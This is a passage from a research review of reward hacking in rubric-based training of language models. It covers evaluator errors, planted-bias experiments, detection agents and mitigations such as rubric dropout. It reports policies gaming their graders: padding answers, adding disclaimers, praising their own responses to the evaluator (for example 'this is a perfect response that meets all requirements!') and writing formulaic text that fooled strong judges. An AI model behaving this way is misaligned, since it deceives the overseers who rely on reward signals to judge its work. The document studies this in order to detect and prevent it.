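| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The weak evaluator was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The strong one costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often settle for a weak one.

The worst candidate was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In medicine, 37.1% of its verdicts gave undeserved credit. That figure understates the problem because it is a share of all verdicts, including many on criteria that the responses met. On a sample of the medical prompts, the panel found that the untrained policy met about 29% of the rubric by weight. If about 29% of the verdicts also concerned criteria that were met, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit for roughly half of the criteria that a response failed, and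 GPT-4o-mini for about one in seven.

Size doesn't explain this. GPT-OSS-20B has fewer parameters than Qwen3-30B-A3B and was nearly as accurate as GPT-OSS-120B.

### How much of the new credit was undeserved

A policy that trains with an imperfect evaluator will improve in some ways and exploit errors in others. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training evaluator now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check, and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

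$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

Suppose the evaluator newly credits a response to the fever question with naming the warning signs (weight 5) and explaining the dose (weight 3). If all three panel members reject the credit for explaining the dose, the rate for this response is 3/(5 + 3), or 37.5%. The researchers computed the rate over 300 test prompts in each domain.

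With the weak evaluator, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong evaluator, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the medical run with the weak evaluator was repeated using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so a more capable policy was no less prone to the problem.

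The rate leaves out the policy's earlier gains, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was undeserved. The rate could also rise partly because real improvements run out. Responses vary from one check to the next, so some criteria will always be newly credited, and once the policy stops improving, a larger share of those credits will be evaluator errors.

The panel's scores show that this policy did stop improving. In the weak medical run, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's reward was still rising. Scores on HealthBench followed a similar course. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 of its prompts:

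| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evaluator | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.280 | 0.277 |
| Strong evaluator | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.313 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak evaluator lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. It still finished well above its starting score, so on this measure training with the weak evaluator was better than no training, though stopping earlier would have been better still. The paper also proposes a warning sign of gaming that uses only the policy's own probabilities.

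The 15–21% that remains with the strong evaluator is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, because a single panel member's approval is enough to clear a criterion. But they also compared the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B's macro-F1 of 0.802 fell within the panel members' range of 0.797 to 0.809. So when the strong evaluator and the panel disagree, the panel may sometimes be wrong.

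GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763 on the same test, only about four points lower, but in training it wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria. A developer who saw only the two test scores might reasonably have picked the cheaper model.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training evaluator gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and described in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter, why the evaluator had been wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size, shown here with invented examples:

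| Error | Share | Invented criterion | Invented text that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | "Explains that the dose depends on weight and tells the parent to check the label" | "Check the label for the dose." |
| The evaluator fills in something the response leaves unsaid | 34.6% | "States that a child who is hard to wake needs urgent care" | "Keep an eye on how sleepy your child is." |
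| The response is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point | 29.4% | "States that doses should be at least four hours apart" | "Give the medicine on a sensible schedule." |

In the first group, the most common problem was a criterion that joined two requirements with "and". Such criteria accounted for 32.9% of all cases, even though the grading instructions told every judge to mark a criterion as met only if the response satisfied all of it. The second group includes missing reasons as well as missing claims, such as a recommendation without the explanation the criterion asked for. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues tested made this kind of error when it credited a one-line answer about nuclear fusion with explaining how mass becomes energy.

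The proportions hardly varied during training, or between domains or evaluators. This suggests that the policy wrote more and more text that any hurried reader might accept, rather than finding a trick specific to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini accepted this text more often. However, one model wrote all the descriptions from the same instructions, which may have made the cases look more alike than they were.

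Judging the whole rubric in one call may have added some errors, since Pan and colleagues found judges are more accurate when they mark criteria separately. But when Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate calls on their medical expert data, agreement changed by less than 1.5 points.

### When a correctly applied rubric rewards worse answers

The second half of the study used the medical run with the strong evaluator, where undeserved credit was least common. The panel of three models compared the trained and untrained policies' answers to 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

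These are mostly the same prompts. Neither vote was a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained policy when it had the rubric and the untrained policy when it didn't.

Without the rubric, the judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
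| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges gave the trained policy lower overall scores, and each preferred the untrained policy on 68% to 73% of prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what the rubrics ask for. They classified 12,956 criteria from these prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things to include. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The last two columns show how much of each type the policy's answers met, by weight:

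| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact is stated | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several items are listed | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer is present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A topic is mentioned | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
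| The content is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was on disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer regardless of the question. Performance fell only on criteria that require the policy to leave something out.

The imbalance arises because a doctor writing a rubric can list what a good answer about fever should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing an answer might say. The policy will eventually write something false or irrelevant that isn't on the list. Adding a relevant-sounding paragraph can therefore earn points and rarely loses any. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

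Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones tended to meet more of the criteria about what to include, with a correlation of 0.53. Length had zero correlation with meeting the criteria about what to avoid.

The drop in factual correctness may come from longer answers rather than a higher rate of false claims. The judges' scale counted errors, with a 7 for none and a 1 for five or more. The judges were also told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. An answer almost three times as long would therefore lose marks even if the share of false claims stayed the same. The data are consistent with this explanation. Within a prompt, answers that met more of the things-to-include criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). A parent is still worse off with four false statements than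 with one.

The overall rating fell less after training with the strong evaluator than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26, and in science by 0.31 rather than 1.65. Even in the best case, science with the strong evaluator, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 and the panel preferred the untrained policy on 407 of the 718 prompts that didn't end in a tie. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. But the rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy never trained on them and the judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the answers to these prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original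 length.

During the same training, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while judges who didn't see the rubric came to favor its answers slightly less. Gunjal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *RuACT* all report gains on HealthBench. HealthBench is more independent than a training reward, but it is also a rubric, and 76.1% of its weight is on things an answer should include.

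### How far the study can be trusted

The explanation for the second result rests on correlations. As the policy met more of the criteria for things to include, its answers got longer and its ratings fell. The researchers didn't test whether training on rebalanced rubrics would restore the ratings, though they suggest this as a next step. They also trained each configuration only once, so their error bars reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.

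The reference judge is a panel of language models, which may share blind spots with the evaluators they are checking. The medical and science experts in the study marked individual criteria on responses from GPT-4 models, but didn't compare the trained and untrained policies' answers. The only evidence that training made the answers worse overall is the panel's ratings, given under instructions that penalised length. It would be useful to have a few physicians read a hundred pairs of answers without knowing which policy produced them.

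### Text written for the evaluator

Policies sometimes also write text that only makes sense as a message to the evaluator. In early runs for *AdvancedIF*, Llama 4 Maverick began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its responses. The reward was 1 if the evaluator marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so a line that swayed the evaluator could raise the reward from 0 to 1.

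In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party, using only five exclamation points. A policy trained with an ordinary Maverick model as the evaluator wrote the invitation, then a muddled count of its exclamation points, then several complete rewrites, each presented as a correction. The policy trained with a fine-tuned evaluator wrote only a clean invitation, but it contained ten exclamation points. Training with the fine-tuned evaluator removed the extra text here but did not get the policy to follow the instruction.

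Another prompt asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. One policy's response followed nearly every joke with a bracketed note on the requirements that joke met, and ended with a statement to the teacher that it had kept to the requested format. This policy was trained without two criteria that the developers later added to discourage such self-praise. These are single examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such text appeared. Other rubric training has produced similar self-praise, along with flattery of the user.

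Longer answers are the most common symptom, and a milder one. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the evaluator. The evaluator, but not the policy, was given ten criteria for each research goal, drawn from a published paper. In early runs the plans became much longer. The researchers expected this, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and language-model judges tend to favour length. They then set a strict limit on the length of the final plan.

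Mahmoud and colleagues cite this project for the concern that gains graded by a copy of the policy may not carry over to stronger evaluators. This is a reasonable concern, since Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most lenient evaluator in their table. But the project's main results are fairly reassuring. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. On medical papers and recent preprints, a jury of leading models found relative improvements of 12% to 22%.

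The grading method may have helped. For each criterion, the evaluator had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws, and list any that it broke. The criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. Goel and colleagues found that this gave better-grounded scores than asking for a yes-or-no answer or a number.

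Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In the small *Autorubric* run, the average validation response shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while its rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The prompts came from *AdvancedIF*, whose human-written requests set many explicit limits on length, format and what to leave out. A rubric that checks such limits rewards brevity, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The run was also short, and gaming may take longer to develop.

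### Evidence from small evaluators

Mahmoud and colleagues did not train any policies with a small open model as the evaluator. GPT-OSS-120B and Maverick are large, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o-mini. The most direct evidence on small evaluators comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the design of the 2022 over-optimisation experiment with small language models as the proxies.

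The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 evaluators with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict those scores without writing any reasoning. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the evaluator's expected score, so tied scores were not the problem.

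Every policy ended in severe reward hacking, whatever the size of its evaluator. Most eventually received the maximum reward of 9 from the evaluator they trained with, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same policies rose and then fell. With larger evaluators, those scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither a larger evaluator nor a penalty for moving too far from the original policy prevented the decline.

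These evaluators gave one overall score, so the researchers also tested whether a rubric would help. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter evaluator used it both in its own training and when scoring the policy. Agreement with the gold standard, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.878 to 0.897. Policies trained with this evaluator still ended in similar reward hacking, even though its level of agreement would look excellent on a fixed test.

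Policies can also learn to game evaluators that reason before scoring. Policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning evaluators kept improving according to GPT-OSS-120B, with a sharp rise after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But one of them, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked and was writing formulaic text that persuaded judges its response was correct. All 100 of the outputs that the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The text also persuaded GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training and preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard.

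This is a serious problem for any study that uses a stronger model as its reference. The reasoning evaluators had learned by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and they probably picked up its blind spots along with its standards. When the researchers left out the imitation step, the policies fooled only the evaluator, and the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them fell as before. A widening gap between evaluator and reference is therefore good evidence of gaming, though a narrow gap does little to rule it out. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel comes from three developers, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

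Even when the small evaluators in this study were given a rubric, they didn't score each criterion separately. The best evidence on separate scoring comes from an 8-billion-parameter probe tested by Xie and colleagues, which ended up giving nearly full marks to a mediocre policy. They didn't have a stronger judge re-score the criteria one by one, so it is unknown how much of that reward came from each kind of error.

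We can only infer from error rates how much a policy would exploit a small evaluator. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues tested wrongly marked criteria as met in 33.7% of its verdicts, close to Qwen3-30B-A3B's 31.0% on science and well above GPT-4o-mini's 19.8%. The data and reference judges behind these figures differ, but a policy would probably exploit such an evaluator at least as much as it exploited GPT-4o-mini.

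The 1.7-billion-parameter probe overrated the policy trained on its rewards by a wide margin, even though its rate of wrong "met" verdicts was 6.7%, not much higher than GPT-OSS-120B's 5.5%.

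## When does gaming begin, and can it be noticed during training?

Developers see the training reward at every step, but it can't tell them when gaming starts. Wang and colleagues, who build known biases into a judge, write a judge's score as

$$J = r + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is the response's true quality, $B$ is credit that comes from the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The policy may have improved by 0.10. Or it may have become 0.05 worse while learning to collect an extra 0.15 in undeserved credit. The reward curve looks the same in both cases.

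In all four training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. This happened even with the weak evaluator, where the reference panel's scores had peaked around the middle of training.

### Planting a known bias

Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL in which both parts of the score are visible. One judge marks the response against its rubric and gives a clean reward between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for one planted shortcut. The policy trains on

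$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response uses the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. "Clean" means only that the reward lacks the planted bias, since the first judge has biases of its own. When two of the researchers marked a sample of responses by hand, their scores differed from the clean reward by 0.095 on average.

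The researchers tried four shortcuts on the medical conversations in HealthBench and the instruction-following tasks in VerInstruct. The lexical shortcut was a favoured wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone shortcut was a polite or reassuring ending. The self-praise shortcut was a claim that the response meets the user's needs, and the format shortcut was a rigid three-part structure.

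Gaming appeared in every setting except two of the eight, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that the policy used the shortcut too rarely in these two settings to learn from the bonus. If no response in a group earns the bonus, it has no effect on the advantages, just like an unreachable criterion. Longer training might still have produced gaming in both settings.

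### Putting a date on the start

CHERRL defines the start of gaming as the first step where two measurements both pass a threshold. The first is the reward gap, the average of $J_{\text{biased}} - J_{\text{clean}}$ over the step's responses. This difference is 0.5 for a response with the shortcut and 0 for any other, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses received the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring responses (total reward of at least 0.99) that match a text pattern for the shortcut.

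The researchers smoothed both measurements over five steps. They combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gave twelve possible starting steps for each run. They took the most common one as the start and reported the full range:

| Prompts and shortcut | Start | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
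| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The two measurements are less independent than they look. A mediocre response with a clean reward of 0.49 counts as high-scoring if it earns the bonus, while a response without the bonus needs a clean reward of 0.99. Shortcut responses will therefore fill the high-scoring group soon after they become common. Also, neither measurement requires the clean reward to fall.

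The shortcuts were visible before these dates. Two of the researchers read high-scoring responses from different parts of each run without knowing which part each response came from. In five of the six runs, at least 70% of the responses sampled 10 to 30 steps before the range began already showed the shortcut in some form. The start is best understood as the point where a shortcut becomes a common way to earn reward.

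### Why some shortcuts start earlier

The last column of the table shows how closely each shortcut went with good answers in the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as good if its clean reward was above 0.5. They then divided the odds of finding the shortcut in a good answer by the odds of finding it in any other answer. Here is an invented example for self-praise:

| | Praises itself | Doesn't | Odds |
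|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good answers | 10 | 90 | 10/90 = 0.11 |
| 100 other answers | 20 | 80 | 20/80 = 0.25 |

The odds ratio is 0.11/0.25, or 0.44, so self-praise appears mostly in poor answers. A response that praises itself gains 0.5 from the bonus but tends to earn less clean reward, so its lead over its group is smaller. When the odds ratio is near 1, self-praise does not come with lower clean reward, and GRPO reinforces it sooner.

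The six runs fit this account loosely. Their odds ratios and starting steps have a rank correlation of −0.83, but six unrelated pairs would have one at least that strong about 6% of the time. Much of the pattern also comes from the two self-praise runs, which aren't really separate evidence because they use the same kind of shortcut.

The odds ratio also depends on how many early steps the researchers count. If they count the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, it is 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the lexical shortcut on HealthBench. That reverses their order and predicts that format would start first, but it started 210 steps later.

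On HealthBench, the lexical shortcut also started earlier when the bonus was larger. It started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

A second factor is how easily the policy can produce the shortcut, which affects how fast gaming spreads once it has started. Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to use each shortcut 300 times. It succeeded 100% of the time for the lexical shortcut, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. In training, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start in every run except the format one.

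Varying the size of the bonus gave better evidence for this second factor. The format shortcut reached 30% of responses at about step 311 whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, so a larger incentive didn't help the policy write the structure sooner. But format was the only difficult shortcut in the study, and it may differ from the others in ways besides difficulty.

### What the gaming cost

The researchers tested the HealthBench policies on HealthBench and the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions:

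| Reward used in training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean reward | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| With lexical bonus | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| With tone bonus | 43.2 | – |
| With format bonus | – | 27.3 |
| With self-praise bonus | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Every policy that gamed its reward did worse than the one trained on the clean reward. Self-praise started latest and did the most damage, leaving both policies that learned it worse than before training. Its low odds ratio may be one reason. Self-praise usually appears in poor answers, so rewarding it may also reinforce other features of those answers.

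A general chat test could have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, while the policy trained on the clean reward scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the shortcut also misled the Arena-Hard judge.

Natural biases are probably harder to study than these. A real evaluator has many overlapping biases, and few are likely to give a single phrase half the full clean reward. Weaker biases may take longer to emerge, as the smaller lexical bonus did, and may never have such a clear start.

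### An agent that reads the training log

In an ordinary run, developers have no clean reward to compare with. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detection agent, a language model with software tools, that works from the records a developer would have: the step number, prompt, response, rubric and total reward. It can read samples, run Python and keep notes on possible shortcuts, but it can't see the clean reward or the bonus.

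The agent usually begins by comparing responses from early, middle and late in training. When it suspects a shortcut, it counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps, finds the stretch where the count rises, and reads more responses from there. These are its estimates with Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, alongside those of two other detectors:

| Run | Reference range | Detection agent | Claude Code | Reasoning monitor |
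|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68–79 | 75 | 90 | no alert |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91–95 | 86 | 110 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 115–161 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301–443 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | 450 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 470 | 332 |

Claude Code is a general coding agent, here running Claude Opus 4.7. The monitor read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, without access to the rewards or any tools. The detection agent placed the start of gaming inside the reference range in four runs, and 5 and 6 steps too early in the other two. The agent's procedure seems to matter as well as its model, because Claude Code running on the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, missed the ranges by a total of 80 steps, compared with 11 for the agent.

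These results don't give a false-alarm rate, because the researchers tested the detectors only on the six runs with gaming. The two runs without gaming would have been an obvious control. The early estimates suggest that false alarms are a risk, though. Claude Code placed the start of the format shortcut 180 steps before the reference start because it mistook ordinary formatting for gaming.

The agent can also find when gaming starts but misidentify the shortcut. With Qwen3.5-397B as the underlying model, it placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step from the reference, but described the shortcut as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that report would have changed the wrong part of the reward.

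The agent also had the whole log, including responses from long after gaming began. During training, it would have to recognise a shortcut without those later responses, and the study doesn't test how long that would take. Later responses can also mislead the agent. One version, which used a different model, compared only the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct lexical run and put the start of gaming at step 631, more than 500 steps after the reference start.

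### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalisation gap. It measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from those it would write if it could see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the calculation has three steps:

1. Give the policy 300 prompts with their rubrics and sample ten responses to each.
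2. Compute how likely the policy was to write each response with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token. Then remove the rubric and compute how likely the policy would be to write the same response from the prompt alone.
3. Subtract the first number from the second and average over all 3,000 responses.

In symbols,

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x, C)\right],$$

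where $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric, $y$ is a response written with the rubric in view, $T$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy's probability. Suppose a response about the feverish child has an average log-probability of −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it. The gap is −0.30, which means that removing the rubric lowers the probability of a typical token by about 26%. If training teaches the policy to cover the same points unprompted, the gap moves towards zero.

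The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it sees the rubric, which these policies did. When shown the medical rubrics, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the reference panel, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak evaluator reached without seeing them. Answers written with the rubric also scored high throughout both weak-evaluator runs, so a wider gap meant that the ordinary answers had moved away from good ones. A smaller policy that can't follow a rubric would produce much worse answers to compare against.

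Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both climb early in training can easily correlate this well, so comparing their turning points is a more demanding test. In every run, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 steps of the panel's peak. For the 7-billion-parameter policy in the weak medical run, both peaked at step 250. The peaks also coincided for a 14-billion-parameter policy, while for a 32-billion-parameter policy the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's reward.

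Stopping at the gap's peak in these three runs would have left the reference reward at most 0.13% below its best value, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the training reward's peak. The difference in quality is small, but stopping earlier could save a lot of computing. The 7-billion-parameter run used 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half, and nearly half of its steps came after the gap's peak. The saving would be smaller than that suggests, because a developer has to train past a peak to recognise it.

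The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning what the rubric rewards. It can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things, which is a serious limitation, because it uses the rubric as the definition of a good answer. In the medical run with the strong evaluator, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which would suggest to a developer that training should continue. Yet judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained policy on most prompts.

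### When to stop

Tracking a test score separate from the reward requires a rule for when to act on it. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run after two consecutive declines in that score and keeps the best earlier version of the policy. In simulation, this rule caught 99.3% of the runs with gaming and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy runs, and stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the gaming.

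The amount of computing saved depends heavily on how often the developer runs the test. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%, because most runs were nearly over by the time the score had fallen twice.

These results come from invented training curves. The healthy curves kept rising to the end, with some noise, but real scores often level off. On a plateau where only noise moves the score, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Over five tests, the rule would trigger about 42% of the time. Stopping then does little harm if the policy has finished improving, but it could end a run in which improvement had only paused.

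The HealthBench scores that Mahmoud and colleagues recorded allow a small check of the rule on real training, using the score at every 100th step. With the weak evaluator, the score fell at steps 300 and 400, so the rule would have stopped the run at step 400 and kept the policy from step 200, which was the best. With the strong evaluator, the score never fell twice in a row, so training would have continued. Both choices are right, although the second decline in the weak run was only 0.002 and could be chance.

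### What each check costs and misses

No single check covers every kind of gaming, and the cheaper ones tend to miss more:

| Check | Work involved | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-internalisation gap | 3,000 responses from the policy | Gaps in the rubric |
| Detection agent | An agent's search through the log | Gaming that leaves no visible pattern |
| Reference judge with the rubric | One call per response | Gaps in the rubric, and errors it shares with the evaluator |
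| Reference judge without the rubric | One call per comparison | Text that persuades language models in general |
| People | Hours of reading | Problems too rare to appear in a small sample |

Measuring the gap adds little compute because it requires only the policy. Training in these runs generated roughly 2,000 responses per step, so measuring the gap every 25 steps adds about 6% to the number of responses. Having a panel of three leading models mark one response to each of 300 prompts takes 900 calls per check, or about 17,000 over the run. A single reference judge needs a third as many calls, and *Rubric Dropout* uses one every 20 steps.

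A reference judge is the more direct measure, but it can fail along with the evaluator. The policy that learned to write formulaic, persuasive text fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, even though reading a few of its outputs would have shown that they ignored the request.

People are too slow to check a training run every 25 steps, and they can disagree even when they know which shortcut to look for. In CHERRL, two researchers rated each shortcut as absent, weak or dominant. Their ratings matched 97% of the time on the HealthBench runs, but only 57% of the time for the format shortcut on VerInstruct.

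People monitoring training can save time by reading responses selectively. Wang and colleagues suggest picking a suspicious habit in high-scoring responses, counting how often it appears at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and reading closely where the count rises. A simple text search can count a habit like a closing "feel free" at every step.

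## What makes a rubric reward harder to game?

Stopping a run when gaming starts saves the best policy so far, but the reward is still as easy to game as before. To train for longer, a developer has to change the criteria that count at each step, the contents of the rubric, the evaluator, or the training method. Each change makes some kinds of gaming harder but leaves others possible.

### Leaving out criteria at random

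A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every step, and many of its criteria are stock phrases such as "well-organized" that recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that credit whatever the question. *Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, makes the credit less dependable. At each training step, the software leaves out a random share of the criteria and computes the reward from the rest:

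$$R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. At least three criteria always count, and the criteria are randomly selected again at each step.

The software has to leave out the same criteria for every response in a group. Suppose the fever rubric's aspirin criterion is reworded so that avoiding aspirin earns four points, and two identical responses meet every criterion except explaining the dose. If the software leaves out the dose criterion for the first response, that response scores 11/11, or 1.0. If it leaves out the warning signs criterion for the second, that response scores 6/9, or 0.67. GRPO would then reinforce the first response and discourage the second, although they are identical. If the software leaves out the same criteria for both, they always tie. The total weight in the denominator is also the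 same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO computes the advantages.

The reason dropout might help is that it makes some leads less reliable than others. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's mark on criterion $k$ and the group's average mark. If the software drops each criterion with probability $f$, the response's lead over its group, before any division, has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2.$$

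Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points under the full rubric. One gets the whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of four. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first response's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. The reward is therefore noisier for tricks that satisfy one criterion than for broad improvements.

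The researchers offer this only as intuition. It also suggests that the policy should learn a shortcut more slowly under dropout but may still learn it, because a shortcut that raises the reward under the full rubric still raises it on average under dropout.

### What dropout achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics of about 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to separate test prompts from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, using the benchmarks' own criteria.

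Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the science answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

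These are the average reference scores from steps 400 to 600, in percent:

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score each policy reached. The 8B medical policy peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. After the peak, scores fell more slowly with dropout. In science, the 8B policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout, about a quarter less. When the researchers extended the 8B runs to two passes through the data, the policies with dropout stayed ahead.

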